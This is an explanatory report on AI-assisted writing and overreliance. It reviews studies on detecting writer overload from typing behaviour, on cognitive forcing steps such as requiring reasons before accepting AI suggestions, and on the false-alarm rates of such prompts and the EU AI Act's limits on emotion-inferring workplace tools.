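Alghamdi and Alghizzi caution that pauses and revisions are indirect evidence of thought. Only 12 of the 33 studies recorded times precisely enough to analyze short delays in detail. Most of the feedback came from automated tools that assess a learner's own text, so the delays may differ when an AI writes the first draft. Reading a whole draft takes longer than reading a grammar correction, and the writer may not need to press any keys.

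## Using behaviour to decide when to prompt a check

A writing tool could use pauses, deletions and other behaviour to decide when to suggest a check. Timing checks to catch overloaded writers helps only if software can recognise overload and overloaded writers accept more AI text unchecked. Pauses and revisions are weak evidence of overload, and the evidence linking overload to unchecked acceptance is mainly self-reported.

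### Whether overload leads to unchecked acceptance

In *University students' overreliance on generative AI feedback in the learning process*, Guo and Dong (2026) surveyed 600 undergraduates at Ningbo University in China who had used AI tools for their studies. The students rated 11 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three statements described heavy mental demands, such as tasks with more information than the student could easily manage. Four described handing mental work to AI, and four described overreliance, such as accepting AI feedback without carefully checking it.

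Students who reported more cognitive load also reported more overreliance on AI. Guo and Dong analysed two groups separately, based on whether students said they compared AI feedback with their own understanding before accepting it. Among those who rarely did, students whose load was one standard deviation higher scored 0.56 standard deviations higher on overreliance, holding constant how much mental work they handed to AI. Among those who did compare, the difference was 0.42. Including the indirect link through handing mental work to AI raises these figures to nearly 0.9 and about 0.85.

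Figures this high are a reason for caution because agreeing with any of the 11 statements raised a student's score. Students who tend to agree with whatever they read would therefore appear both overloaded and overreliant. The researchers also checked whether the questions distinguished load from overreliance. For students who rarely compared, the result was 0.893, just under the 0.90 limit above which two sets of questions may be measuring the same thing.

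Even a sound correlation wouldn't show whether overload or reliance on AI came first. Overload may lead students to accept AI feedback unchecked, but students who let AI do their thinking may also learn less and find the next assignment harder. Guo and Dong collected all the answers in a single questionnaire and caution against reading the links as cause and effect.

The survey also compares students with one another, whereas a tool that times its prompts has to pick out moments in one person's work. Students who find their course hard may check less than their classmates all year, whether or not they are overloaded at a particular moment. Such a tool needs evidence that the same writer checks less when overloaded than at other times.

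In maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted more wrong suggestions when the maze was larger. These experiments come closer to a causal test, but larger mazes also made the suggestions harder to check, so mental strain may have had no effect of its own.

### Behaviour that went with accepted errors

A tool could look directly for signs of overreliance instead of measuring cognitive load. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for such signs in the logs of 77 people who worked with a chatbot built on GPT-4. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their value for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

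The researchers planted errors in all three tasks. The chatbot ranked the survival items wrongly, misstated 11 facts from the article and gave 20 false pieces of travel information. It defended these errors when participants challenged them. For the summary and the trip, overreliance was the share of planted errors that appeared in the participant's answer. For the ranking, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it.

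A browser extension recorded mouse movements, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and any gap of more than three seconds without activity. Software then cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar windows. Of the 154 groups it found, 54 passed tests of reliability, and 18 of those went with clearly high or low overreliance. The researchers describe five patterns:

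| Behaviour | Task | With high overreliance | With low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no edits | One to three times a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading at the start | Summary and trip | Not found | Scrolling through the task before doing anything else |
| Consulting the chatbot | Ranking | Returning to its answer for each item | Reading its answer, then ranking the items alone |
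| Moving and editing | Summary | Fast scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Small edits at precise points |
| Hesitating | Ranking | A long pause, then typing and deleting in the chat | Not found |

The hesitation pattern is the most surprising, although it comes from only nine people in one task. These participants seem to have doubted the chatbot and then asked it about their doubts, with questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One recalled discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Such people needed a second source. A prompt telling them to be more sceptical would add little, because they were sceptical already.

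The experiment's design partly creates the link between pasting and overreliance. The chatbot's text was full of planted errors, so people who pasted more of it brought in more errors unless they removed them. Each window was also assigned the person's score for the whole task, so the study can't show that errors got through during the minutes of rapid pasting.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues add that the 15-minute limit may have led people to take shortcuts. Their study also had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance, so it isn't known how often a prompt triggered by these patterns would be justified.

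### Overload and overreliance need different detectors

Most of the patterns that went with high overreliance don't look like a struggle. Someone who scrolls quickly and pastes whole paragraphs may feel little strain, precisely because the AI is doing the work. Four writers who receive the paragraph naming Edwin Marsh as the station's architect show how far the two targets can diverge:

| Writer | Should an overload detector respond? | Should an overreliance detector respond? |
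|---|---|---|
| Struggles with the draft and looks up the architect | Yes | No |
| Struggles with the draft and pastes the paragraph unread | Yes | Yes |
| Works easily and pastes the paragraph unread | No | Yes |
| Works easily and looks up the architect | No | No |

Even a perfect overload detector would interrupt a writer who is already checking the AI text and miss one who pastes it in without effort. Better sensors wouldn't solve this, because the detector would still measure cognitive load rather than whether the writer accepted text without checking it.

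Developers would also need different data to build the two detectors. For overload, they would need behaviour recorded alongside a separate measure of effort. For overreliance, they would need cases where they know the AI was wrong and whether the person accepted its text. Guo and Dong's survey can't supply either, because it contains no behavioural data.

The right response also differs, since an overloaded writer may benefit from less work, such as a search query that is ready to run, while a writer who pastes everything may need a reason to slow down. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that after repeated pasting, a tool could highlight the names and numbers in the pasted text and fetch evidence for them. After a long pause and several similar questions to the chatbot, the tool could suggest other sources. They haven't tested these responses, but the first would at least direct attention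 to the architect's name, without the tool having to guess how the writer feels.

### A reflection prompted by hesitation

*Felt but Not Seen* (Abraham and Čučkov, workshop paper, April 2026) describes a writing tool that tries to respond to the writer's state of mind. It tracks long pauses, repeated deletions, changes in typing speed and sections the writer keeps avoiding, but never writes text for the user. The designers treat hesitation as a possible sign of uncertainty, repeated deletion as possible dissatisfaction with an argument, and avoidance as possible discomfort with a topic.

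When the tool detects something worth raising, it makes a soft sound or a slight visual change at the edge of the workspace, depending on the writer's settings. Writers can also call it up themselves. The tool then offers a comment or question, such as "Are you avoiding this section because the argument isn't clear to you yet?" The writer may answer once, and the tool closes the exchange with a statement. The designers limit the exchange to these three turns so that writers return to their own thinking instead of getting into a long chat.

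The tool keeps a record between exchanges without showing the writer a conversation history. It can detect, for instance, that the writer has rewritten a passage three times or tends to hesitate before conclusions.

Early versions prompted a check after a fixed period of inactivity. Abraham and Čučkov report that this caused disruptive false alarms, with the tool interrupting writers who had paused deliberately rather than out of uncertainty. Academic writers may work slowly because every statement needs evidence, so a long pause can be part of careful work. The short exchange made the mistakes worse because writers couldn't explain that the tool was wrong about the pause.

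The paper reports neither the number of users nor any measured results, so it can't show how common these interruptions were or whether later versions avoided them. It does identify a problem with any prompt based on pauses, which is that the writer may have stopped to read a source.

The tool also prompts writers to reflect on what they think, not to verify facts, and reflection won't reveal that Albert Finch designed the station. If a writer pastes the sentence about Edwin Marsh and moves on, the tool has no hesitation or deletion to detect. According to Abraham and Čučkov, writers who already valued their own thinking took to the tool readily, while those who wanted efficiency found it frustrating. If writers who want efficiency also check less, the tool may appeal least to those who most need a prompt.

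### Help timed by skin conductance and mouse movement

The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from a study that didn't involve writing. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), Liu, Karoui and colleagues had 32 people answer multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, such as how a turbocharger works. Electrodes on two fingers measured skin conductance, which rises with sweating and is a common sign of arousal. Software also recorded how often the mouse pointer changed vertical direction and how long it stayed still.

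One statistical model estimated cognitive load from skin conductance and another from mouse movement. Both also accounted for whether the question was easy or hard. The software offered help if the higher of the two estimates exceeded a threshold. Participants who accepted could select any part of the question and get an explanation from Llama 2 7B, a small language model.

An opening block of 20 questions adjusted the models to each person's own ratings of load. After that, the threshold started at 12 and changed after every question:

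| What happened | Change in threshold |
|---|---|
| No help offered, right answer | +1 |
| No help offered, wrong answer | −4 |
| Help accepted, right answer | −1 |
| Help accepted, wrong answer | −2 |
| Help declined, right answer | +4 |
| Help declined, wrong answer | +2 |

Suppose a participant gets the first question wrong without an offer of help. The threshold falls from 12 to 8, which makes an offer more likely next time. If the participant then accepts help and answers correctly, the threshold falls to 7. If they decline the next offer and still answer correctly, it rises to 11.

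Each participant completed 20 questions with these rules, 20 with the rules reversed and 20 with random changes to the threshold, in random order. The help itself was the same in all three conditions.

| Timing of help | Right answers | Offers per 20 questions | Offers accepted | Accuracy in detecting need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the person | 62% | 14.0 | 9.8 | 61% |
| Random | 55% | 11.2 | 6.8 | 48% |
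| Reversed | 51% | 11.5 | 6.0 | 43% |

Liu, Karoui and colleagues highlight a rise in right answers from 41% to 62%. The 41% comes from the opening block, which everyone completed before the adaptive help began, so the rise includes the benefit of getting any help, as well as practice. The fairer comparison, with random timing, shows a statistically significant gain of seven percentage points. However, people also accepted about three more offers when the timing matched their needs, so they had more help as well as better-timed help.

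The paper also reports that missed needs fell from 50.9% to 22.9%. A missed need was a question on which the participant reported needing help but the system did not detect that need. The average of participants' individual rates was 21% with matched timing, 43% with random timing and 44% with reversed timing.

A system can miss few needs simply by offering help often, and this one offered it on 70% of questions. The published averages give a rough estimate of how selective it was. If it missed 22.9% of needs and was right 61% of the time overall, people needed help on about 11.5 of every 20 questions. Of its 14 offers per 20 questions, about nine would have been needed and five would not. Offering help on every question would have missed no needs and been right about 57% of the time, so the sensors and personal thresholds added only about four percentage points of accuracy.

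The method would be hard to transfer to a text editor. Its rules depend on whether each answer was right, and a text editor has no answer key for a paragraph about a railway station. If it had one, it could correct the architect's name directly. The method also requires electrodes, which most writers don't have, and questions whose difficulty is known in advance.

The study didn't use typing signals or test a writing task. It offered people help with a question rather than asking them to verify an AI's answer, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that well-timed prompts make people check more.

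Timely help may increase overreliance. Several participants waited for help or became frustrated when it didn't arrive. One said of a block with more help, "I was chilling because I knew the AI would help me anyway". Liu, Karoui and colleagues worry that people who trust the timing will rely more on the guidance. Writers could similarly start to assume that text needs no check when no prompt appears.

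### Pauses that bring more AI text

Some writing tools already respond when a writer pauses, but they suggest more text instead of prompting a check. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of such a tool with 30 people from universities and technology companies. The first gave text only on request. The second suggested a continuation after the writer stopped typing for more than two seconds. The third also took account of which earlier suggestions the writer had accepted, changed or rejected.

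Near the beginning of a document, the fourth version waited longer before making a suggestion and ignored the history of earlier choices. Later it waited less and used that history. The researchers chose this policy because, in simulations, suggestions fitted the author's intentions better as a document progressed.

Writers accepted 18.6% of suggestions from the second version, 21.6% from the third and 27.9% from the fourth. They spent an average of about 31 minutes editing with the adaptive version, compared with 46 when they had to request text. The adaptive policy may therefore have improved the timing of suggestions, but it also changed the information each suggestion was based on, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

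Fang and colleagues did not measure whether the accepted text was correct. A higher acceptance rate could mean that writers accepted more true and useful sentences, or that they had become less careful. The researchers also trained a small model with predicted acceptance as its only reward. Their measure compares a suggestion with text that a person wrote or approved, so it rejects some changes of fact or intention. But if that person overlooked a false claim, the reward favours suggestions that repeat it.

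To get writers to check more, an adaptive policy would need another goal, such as reducing the number of wrong claims left in the text, with a penalty for each needless interruption. This would require drafts with known errors, because an editor can automatically count acceptances but not undetected mistakes.

### False alarms when overload is rare

The survey participants apparently needed help on more than half of the questions. Most writers are probably overloaded much less often, and more of a detector's alarms are false when the state it detects is rare.

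Consider an illustrative case in which software divides a writer's work into 1,000 windows and the writer is overloaded in 5% of them. The detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it recognises 80% of overloaded windows. Its specificity is 90%, meaning that it stays silent in 90% of the others. The numbers of prompts are

right prompts = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 40

false alarms = 1,000 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 95

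Only 40 of the 135 prompts, or about 30%, would reach an overloaded writer. If each window lasts 30 seconds, the 1,000 windows cover a little over eight hours, and a prompt would appear every 3.7 minutes on average.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Case | Right prompts | False alarms | Share of prompts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 40 | 95 | 30% |
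| Sensitivity of 100% | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Specificity of 99% | 40 | About 10 | 81% |
| Overload in 20% of windows | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Staying silent in more of the ordinary windows greatly increases the share of prompts that are right, while recognising every overloaded window barely increases it. Liu, Karoui and colleagues recommend the opposite priority for tasks in which one difficulty leads to the next, arguing that missing a moment of struggle can do more harm than offering unnecessary help. That is reasonable for a survey in which people need help with every other question and can decline it with a click. It suits writers much less if they are rarely overloaded and each prompt interrupts their thinking.

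The 90% specificity is also optimistic. The same published averages give the survey system a sensitivity of about 77% and a specificity of only about 39%. With overload in 5% of windows, those rates would produce about 39 correct prompts and 577 false alarms. The system's threshold rules might have reduced the number of offers in such a setting, but applying them would still have required knowing which answers were right.

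So far, this arithmetic counts a prompt as right if the writer is overloaded, even if there is nothing to check. Suppose that a quarter of all windows contain new AI text with three claims each, that 2% of the claims are wrong, and that neither rate depends on overload. The 135 prompts would then fall on about two wrong claims:

135 × 0.25 × 3 × 0.02 = 2.0

The 95 false alarms would account for about 1.4 of those errors and the 40 correct prompts for 0.6, because there are more false alarms. A prompt based on a wrong reading of the writer's state can therefore still coincide with a false claim.

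About 101 of the prompts would appear when there was no new AI text. An editor that records where text came from, as InkSync does, could leave those out and still cover the same two errors with about 34 prompts. Under these assumptions, this would remove three quarters of the interruptions without any better measure of the writer's state. Signs of overload would add useful information only if writers let more errors through when overloaded, and neither the student survey nor the chatbot experiment has shown that they do.

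### Privacy and monitoring at work

A record of how someone writes can reveal more than the finished text. Abraham and Čučkov point out that writers choose to show their words but may regard their hesitations, deletions and avoided sections as private. They suggest processing the data only on the writer's device, explaining what kinds of behaviour the software tracks, and letting writers decide how closely it monitors them.

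Those choices matter more when an employer supplies the tool. An editor could use the same log that the tool uses to prompt a journalist to check a name to see how often that journalist pauses, pastes or ignores a warning. Technology companies already sell products that they say detect workers' attention, concentration and stress, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025). Writers who expect a manager to see the log may change how they work, for instance by opening a source without reading it.

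Some of these tools may be illegal in the European Union. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Biometric data here includes data about behaviour. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give inferring emotions from the way someone types as an example of a banned use, according to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025). The law firm Freshfields also lists typing style among the biometric data the ban covers.

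The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that, under the guidelines, the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text. Under this rule, an employer's software could therefore infer anger from the wording of an email, but not from the rhythm of the writer's typing.

It is less clear whether cognitive load counts as an emotion. The Act's examples of emotions include happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a developer could argue that mental effort is excluded too. But the Future of Privacy Forum reports that, under the guidelines, emotion should be read broadly and the medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring for stress or burnout. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists AI that monitors the attention of students or teachers as an example of what the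 ban covers. Attention is closer to cognitive load than to anger, so an employer or university that inferred overload from typing would be taking a legal risk.

The risk would grow if the tool described the writer's state in emotional terms. Inferring frustration from a long pause comes much closer to the guidelines' own example than only reporting the pause. Abraham and Čučkov's idea that avoidance may signal discomfort could cause the same problem in a workplace or university, even though their tool is meant to support the writer.

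According to the Future of Privacy Forum, two further points remain unsettled. One is whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, as a text editor might. The other is the definition of biometric data, which is disputed. Under the Commission's guidelines, the data doesn't have to identify a particular person. Under EU data protection law it does, and under the AI Act, the Act's own definition should be read in the light of that law. If the stricter definition applied, typing data that couldn't identify the writer might fall outside the ban. The guidelines can't settle the matter because they aren't binding.

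The ban applies to employers who use such systems and companies that sell them. According to the same workplace-law article, it covers virtual workplaces and the whole employment relationship, from recruitment to dismissal. Outside work and education, software that infers emotions from biometric data isn't banned under this rule, but the Act classes it as high-risk. The rule therefore treats a novelist who buys a typing monitor for private use differently from a reporter whose newspaper installs one.

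A prompt triggered by pasted AI text would probably avoid the ban because it doesn't infer an emotion. The editor needs to detect only that a new claim has entered the draft and that the writer hasn't yet checked it. Data protection law would still apply to any log of that behaviour, and an employer could still misuse the log.

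## Steps that make the writer think before accepting

Writers can ignore a prompt, even a well-timed one. A cognitive forcing function is an interface step that is harder to ignore because it makes people think before they can see or accept AI output. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first plausible diagnosis.

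In a text editor, the step could take several forms:

| Step | What happens before the AI's paragraph enters the draft |
|---|---|
| Request | The paragraph stays hidden until the writer clicks a button |
| Answer first | The writer notes down who they think designed the station |
| Wait | The paragraph appears after 30 seconds |
| Give a reason | The writer types why the sentence about Edwin Marsh should go in |

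These steps don't need a confidence score or a guess about the writer's state of mind, but they also don't check whether the architect's name is right. A writer who knows nothing about the station has no first answer to compare with "Marsh", and can type "sounds right" in a box for reasons. A step helps only if it leads the writer to notice a problem or look something up.

### The original experiment

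In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the first three steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a confidence percentage. Others had to request the suggestion, give their own answer first or wait 30 seconds, and some had no AI.

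The researchers analysed the three steps as one group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences. The averages for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| Measure | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
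| Complexity of the system (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

The steps reduced overreliance, but people with no AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Over all the questions, the steps made no reliable difference, perhaps because the extra thought also led people to reject some good advice. A rough calculation from the published averages shows that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% if they had to take a step first.

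People found the AI more complex to use when it included a step that made them think before accepting its suggestions. Lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system were associated with better performance when the AI was wrong, so a designer who relied on user ratings might remove the steps that helped.

To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. In the half with higher scores, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which could be due to chance. The researchers warn that the steps may mostly help people who already like to think hard.

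Their own data only partly support this warning. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the first and from 9% to 26% in the second. The groups differed more on the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a later study of 373 people making psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

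### Giving a reason for each decision

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports the test closest to a writer's work. Students in a university data science course drafted a short proposal, then each received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One of the flawed suggestions offered a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended an irrelevant data source, drew a faulty conclusion from possible results, or proposed an unsuitable structure.

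Sixty-five students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason. Students who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the other group. Acceptance fell for all four kinds of flaw, including the fictitious references. The students who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the sound suggestions (86% compared with 81%), though that difference could be due to chance. This is a better result than in the meal experiment, because requiring reasons did not reduce acceptance of good advice.

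The reasons students gave were often thin. Those who accepted flawed suggestions wrote comments such as "worth adding", and one welcomed the fictitious references because "extra evidence always nice". Some repeated the AI's argument for the change. Students who rejected the faulty conclusion usually identified the flaw, but many of those who rejected the irrelevant data source or the unsuitable structure just called the change unnecessary. Having to write a reason may have slowed students down enough to reject a weak suggestion, even if they couldn't say what was wrong with it.

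### Questions about the AI's plan

Some AI tools show a plan before they write a draft. For the paragraph about the station, one step might be "Name the architect and describe his other stations". A writer who asks what this step assumes may realise that the AI has no document naming the architect.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of question, which they call argument analysis, in an experiment with 214 people. Each participant reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced in advance for five writing tasks: a library notice, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, the minutes of a council meeting and a news summary. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One had an incorrect step, one lacked an essential step and one had irrelevant steps.

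Participants first rated how ready the AI's work was. They then did one of the following, depending on their group:

| Group | People | Required step |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Pick a step of the plan and identify what the AI assumed |
| What if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Do the assumptions exercise, then the what-if exercise |
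| No step | 60 | Click "Proceed" |

In the assumptions exercise, people had to choose an answer from a short list or write their own for at least one step of the plan. The software didn't mark answers as right or wrong. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted a participant as overreliant on a task if, in their feedback, they accepted a plan or draft that contained an error.

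Overreliance was lowest in the group that did the assumptions exercise, but the only statistically reliable difference was from the what-if group, which had the highest rate. Neither exercise differed reliably from clicking "Proceed", so the experiment doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the assumptions exercise was the most effective at reducing overreliance and that it didn't increase cognitive load.

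An appendix conflicts with the main results, which put the assumptions group first. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, it lists accuracy as 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both exercises, 52% for no step and 58% for the what-if group. It also reverses the order of the tasks, with higher accuracy on those that contained errors. Both reversals would make sense if the adjusted figures were the share of wrong judgements, but the paper labels them as accuracy and doesn't explain the conflict.

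Participants rated their own cognitive load after each task, and these ratings did not differ reliably among the four groups. People found the assumptions exercise less mentally demanding than the two exercises combined. They rated the combination most helpful, although it did not reliably reduce overreliance.

In separate interviews with 12 people, the assumptions exercise helped one participant notice that the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the source material. Noticing this could lead a writer to check an architect's name. However, the errors planted in the main experiment concerned how the AI approached the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find a false fact in an otherwise sensible plan.

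### A disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer

A step that reduces overreliance may also make people reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both effects in 400 people who received advice from GPT-4o. They answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw the AI's advice and answered again.

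One group saw ordinary AI advice, a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with improbable words highlighted. The fourth group saw AI-written arguments for an unnamed option, or an explanation of an estimate without the final calculation.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, any move towards the AI's estimate counts as following the advice.

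| Advice | Followed good advice (logic) | Followed bad advice (logic) | Followed good advice (jars) | Followed bad advice (jars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

Withholding the answer reduced overreliance in both tasks. But in the jar task, it also made people ignore much more of the good advice. Relative to the time they took for their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it in full. On the logic questions, highlighting reduced overreliance. People also followed less of the good advice, though that drop could be due to chance.

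The disclaimer was the only addition that improved the balance between following good and bad advice, and only on the logic questions. That result has a P-value of 0.04 and is one of 36 comparisons in the paper's main table, so it is weak evidence for disclaimers. In the classroom experiment, every student saw a notice that AI content can include mistakes, and those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted most of the flawed suggestions.

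Even participants given ordinary advice had committed to their own answer before seeing it. They still followed 56% of the bad advice on the logic questions, so answering first can still leave a lot of overreliance. Bo and colleagues also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder to verify could make them warier but couldn't lead them to check the advice against those sources.

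Leaving people to work out part of the AI's output may not be the best way to make them think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar using suggested solutions. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

### A question beside every sentence

Thinking-box, a tool for AI-assisted search, puts a neutral checking question beside every sentence of an answer. The questions come from a list of common patterns in AI errors, and the tool never gives a verdict. For the sentence about Edwin Marsh, the question might be whether an independent source links him to this station.

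KAIST Wonder Lab's *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) reports that, in a study with 16 participants, the questions made people significantly better at filtering out distorted claims. The questions also took more time and imposed more cognitive load than a version in which an AI judged the answer. The lab gives no figures for these effects.

Every sentence gets a question, so the writer can't mistake an unmarked sentence for a safe one. The questions also avoid the risk that a second model gives a confident but wrong verdict. But they don't help the writer choose where to start, and a question about the opening year takes as much attention as one about the architect.

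*Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025) tested similar thinking prompts with 20 people as they used an AI search tool. In interviews, some said the prompts made them wonder where the answers had come from. Others used the prompts to ask for better sources or to decide what to search for next.

### The cost when the text is right

A step that applies to every suggestion catches errors without anyone having to predict where they are, but it also slows the writer down on correct text. The classroom experiment gives a rough estimate of the delay. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time to decide on all eight suggestions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without. That is about 22 extra seconds per suggestion, or three minutes in total. With reasons, the average student accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion, which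 is worth the extra three minutes.

But half of those suggestions were flawed. Suppose instead that a writer gets 50 suggestions and only one is wrong. Giving reasons for all of them would take an extra 18 minutes and lower the chance of accepting the wrong one from 65% to 41%. The time spent for each error kept out would be

50 × 22 seconds ÷ 0.24 ≈ 76 minutes

That is more than the 60 minutes it takes to correct a published mistake in the earlier examples. With these figures, the step saves time overall only if more than about one suggestion in 40 is wrong. The true threshold may be higher, because writers who rarely meet an error have less reason to expect one.

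Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. This would save time, but the software would have to predict where the AI is wrong or the person needs help, and the steps would lose their main advantage over a confidence score. A simpler rule could require the writer to give a reason only when an edit adds a new factual claim, which InkSync already detects fairly well.

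### Habit and the off switch

People can complete a required step without thinking, and some students in the classroom experiment did so within a single session. Of the 64 who had to give reasons, 10 still accepted all eight suggestions. Their median time was 123 seconds, less than half that of the others. Some students gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens once a step becomes routine. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, the median session in Bo and colleagues' study was under ten minutes, and the study of AI plans lasted about an hour. Tao and colleagues observed one class activity. KAIST Wonder Lab says that Thinking-box fosters lasting habits of checking, but it reports no follow-up to support this.

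Research on phone use gives a reason to expect the effect to fade. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to slow down endless scrolling through short videos, warns that people may respond to a fixed obstacle at first but gradually ignore it as the novelty wears off. Even that study, which lasted seven days, was too short to measure this change.

Writers may also switch the step off. Participants had to give reasons and answer questions about the AI's plan, but a commercial editor would probably let users turn these steps off. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects users to abandon consumer tools that require mental effort, though professionals in high-stakes fields such as healthcare may accept them.

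*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested six obstacles, including one that made people draft their own reply before seeing the chatbot's and another that made them hold down four number keys to read it. An obstacle that kept one person involved could get in another's way, depending on their goals and how they worked.

### When the writer is already overloaded

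When a tool detects signs of overload, the writer may be less likely to check the AI text, but a required step adds work when they have the least attention to spare. Someone struggling to finish a paragraph might type "fine" in the box for reasons, or leave the AI text unread until the deadline and then accept it all. Ghosh and colleagues found no measurable increase in load in their experiment, but this is weak evidence about overloaded writers because they did not select people who were already overloaded.

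Frequent false alarms make these steps take more of the writer's time. In the last section's example, limiting prompts to new AI text left about 34 prompts in just over eight hours, covering about 100 claims, two of them wrong. Giving a reason for each claim, at 22 seconds per claim, would take the writer about 37 minutes and prevent half an error on average. The steps would prevent more errors in the same time if overloaded writers let more errors through than other writers do, but that remains unproven.

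Making AI help depend on effort could be even worse, because a writer who is stuck might wait longest for it. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes a writing tool that releases AI functions gradually as the writer engages with the task. This could help a writer who is working well keep thinking independently.

An overloaded writer may do better with a step that postpones the decision. The editor could let the sentence about Edwin Marsh into the draft, keep it marked as unchecked, and require a decision before the writer exports the document. By then the writer would have finished the paragraph, and the editor could offer a search query alongside the claim. InkSync's separate audit stage is similar, and people using it caught about half of the errors that had survived editing. Nobody has tested whether postponing checks works for writers under strain, who may reach the end of the document with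 many claims left to check and no time to do it.
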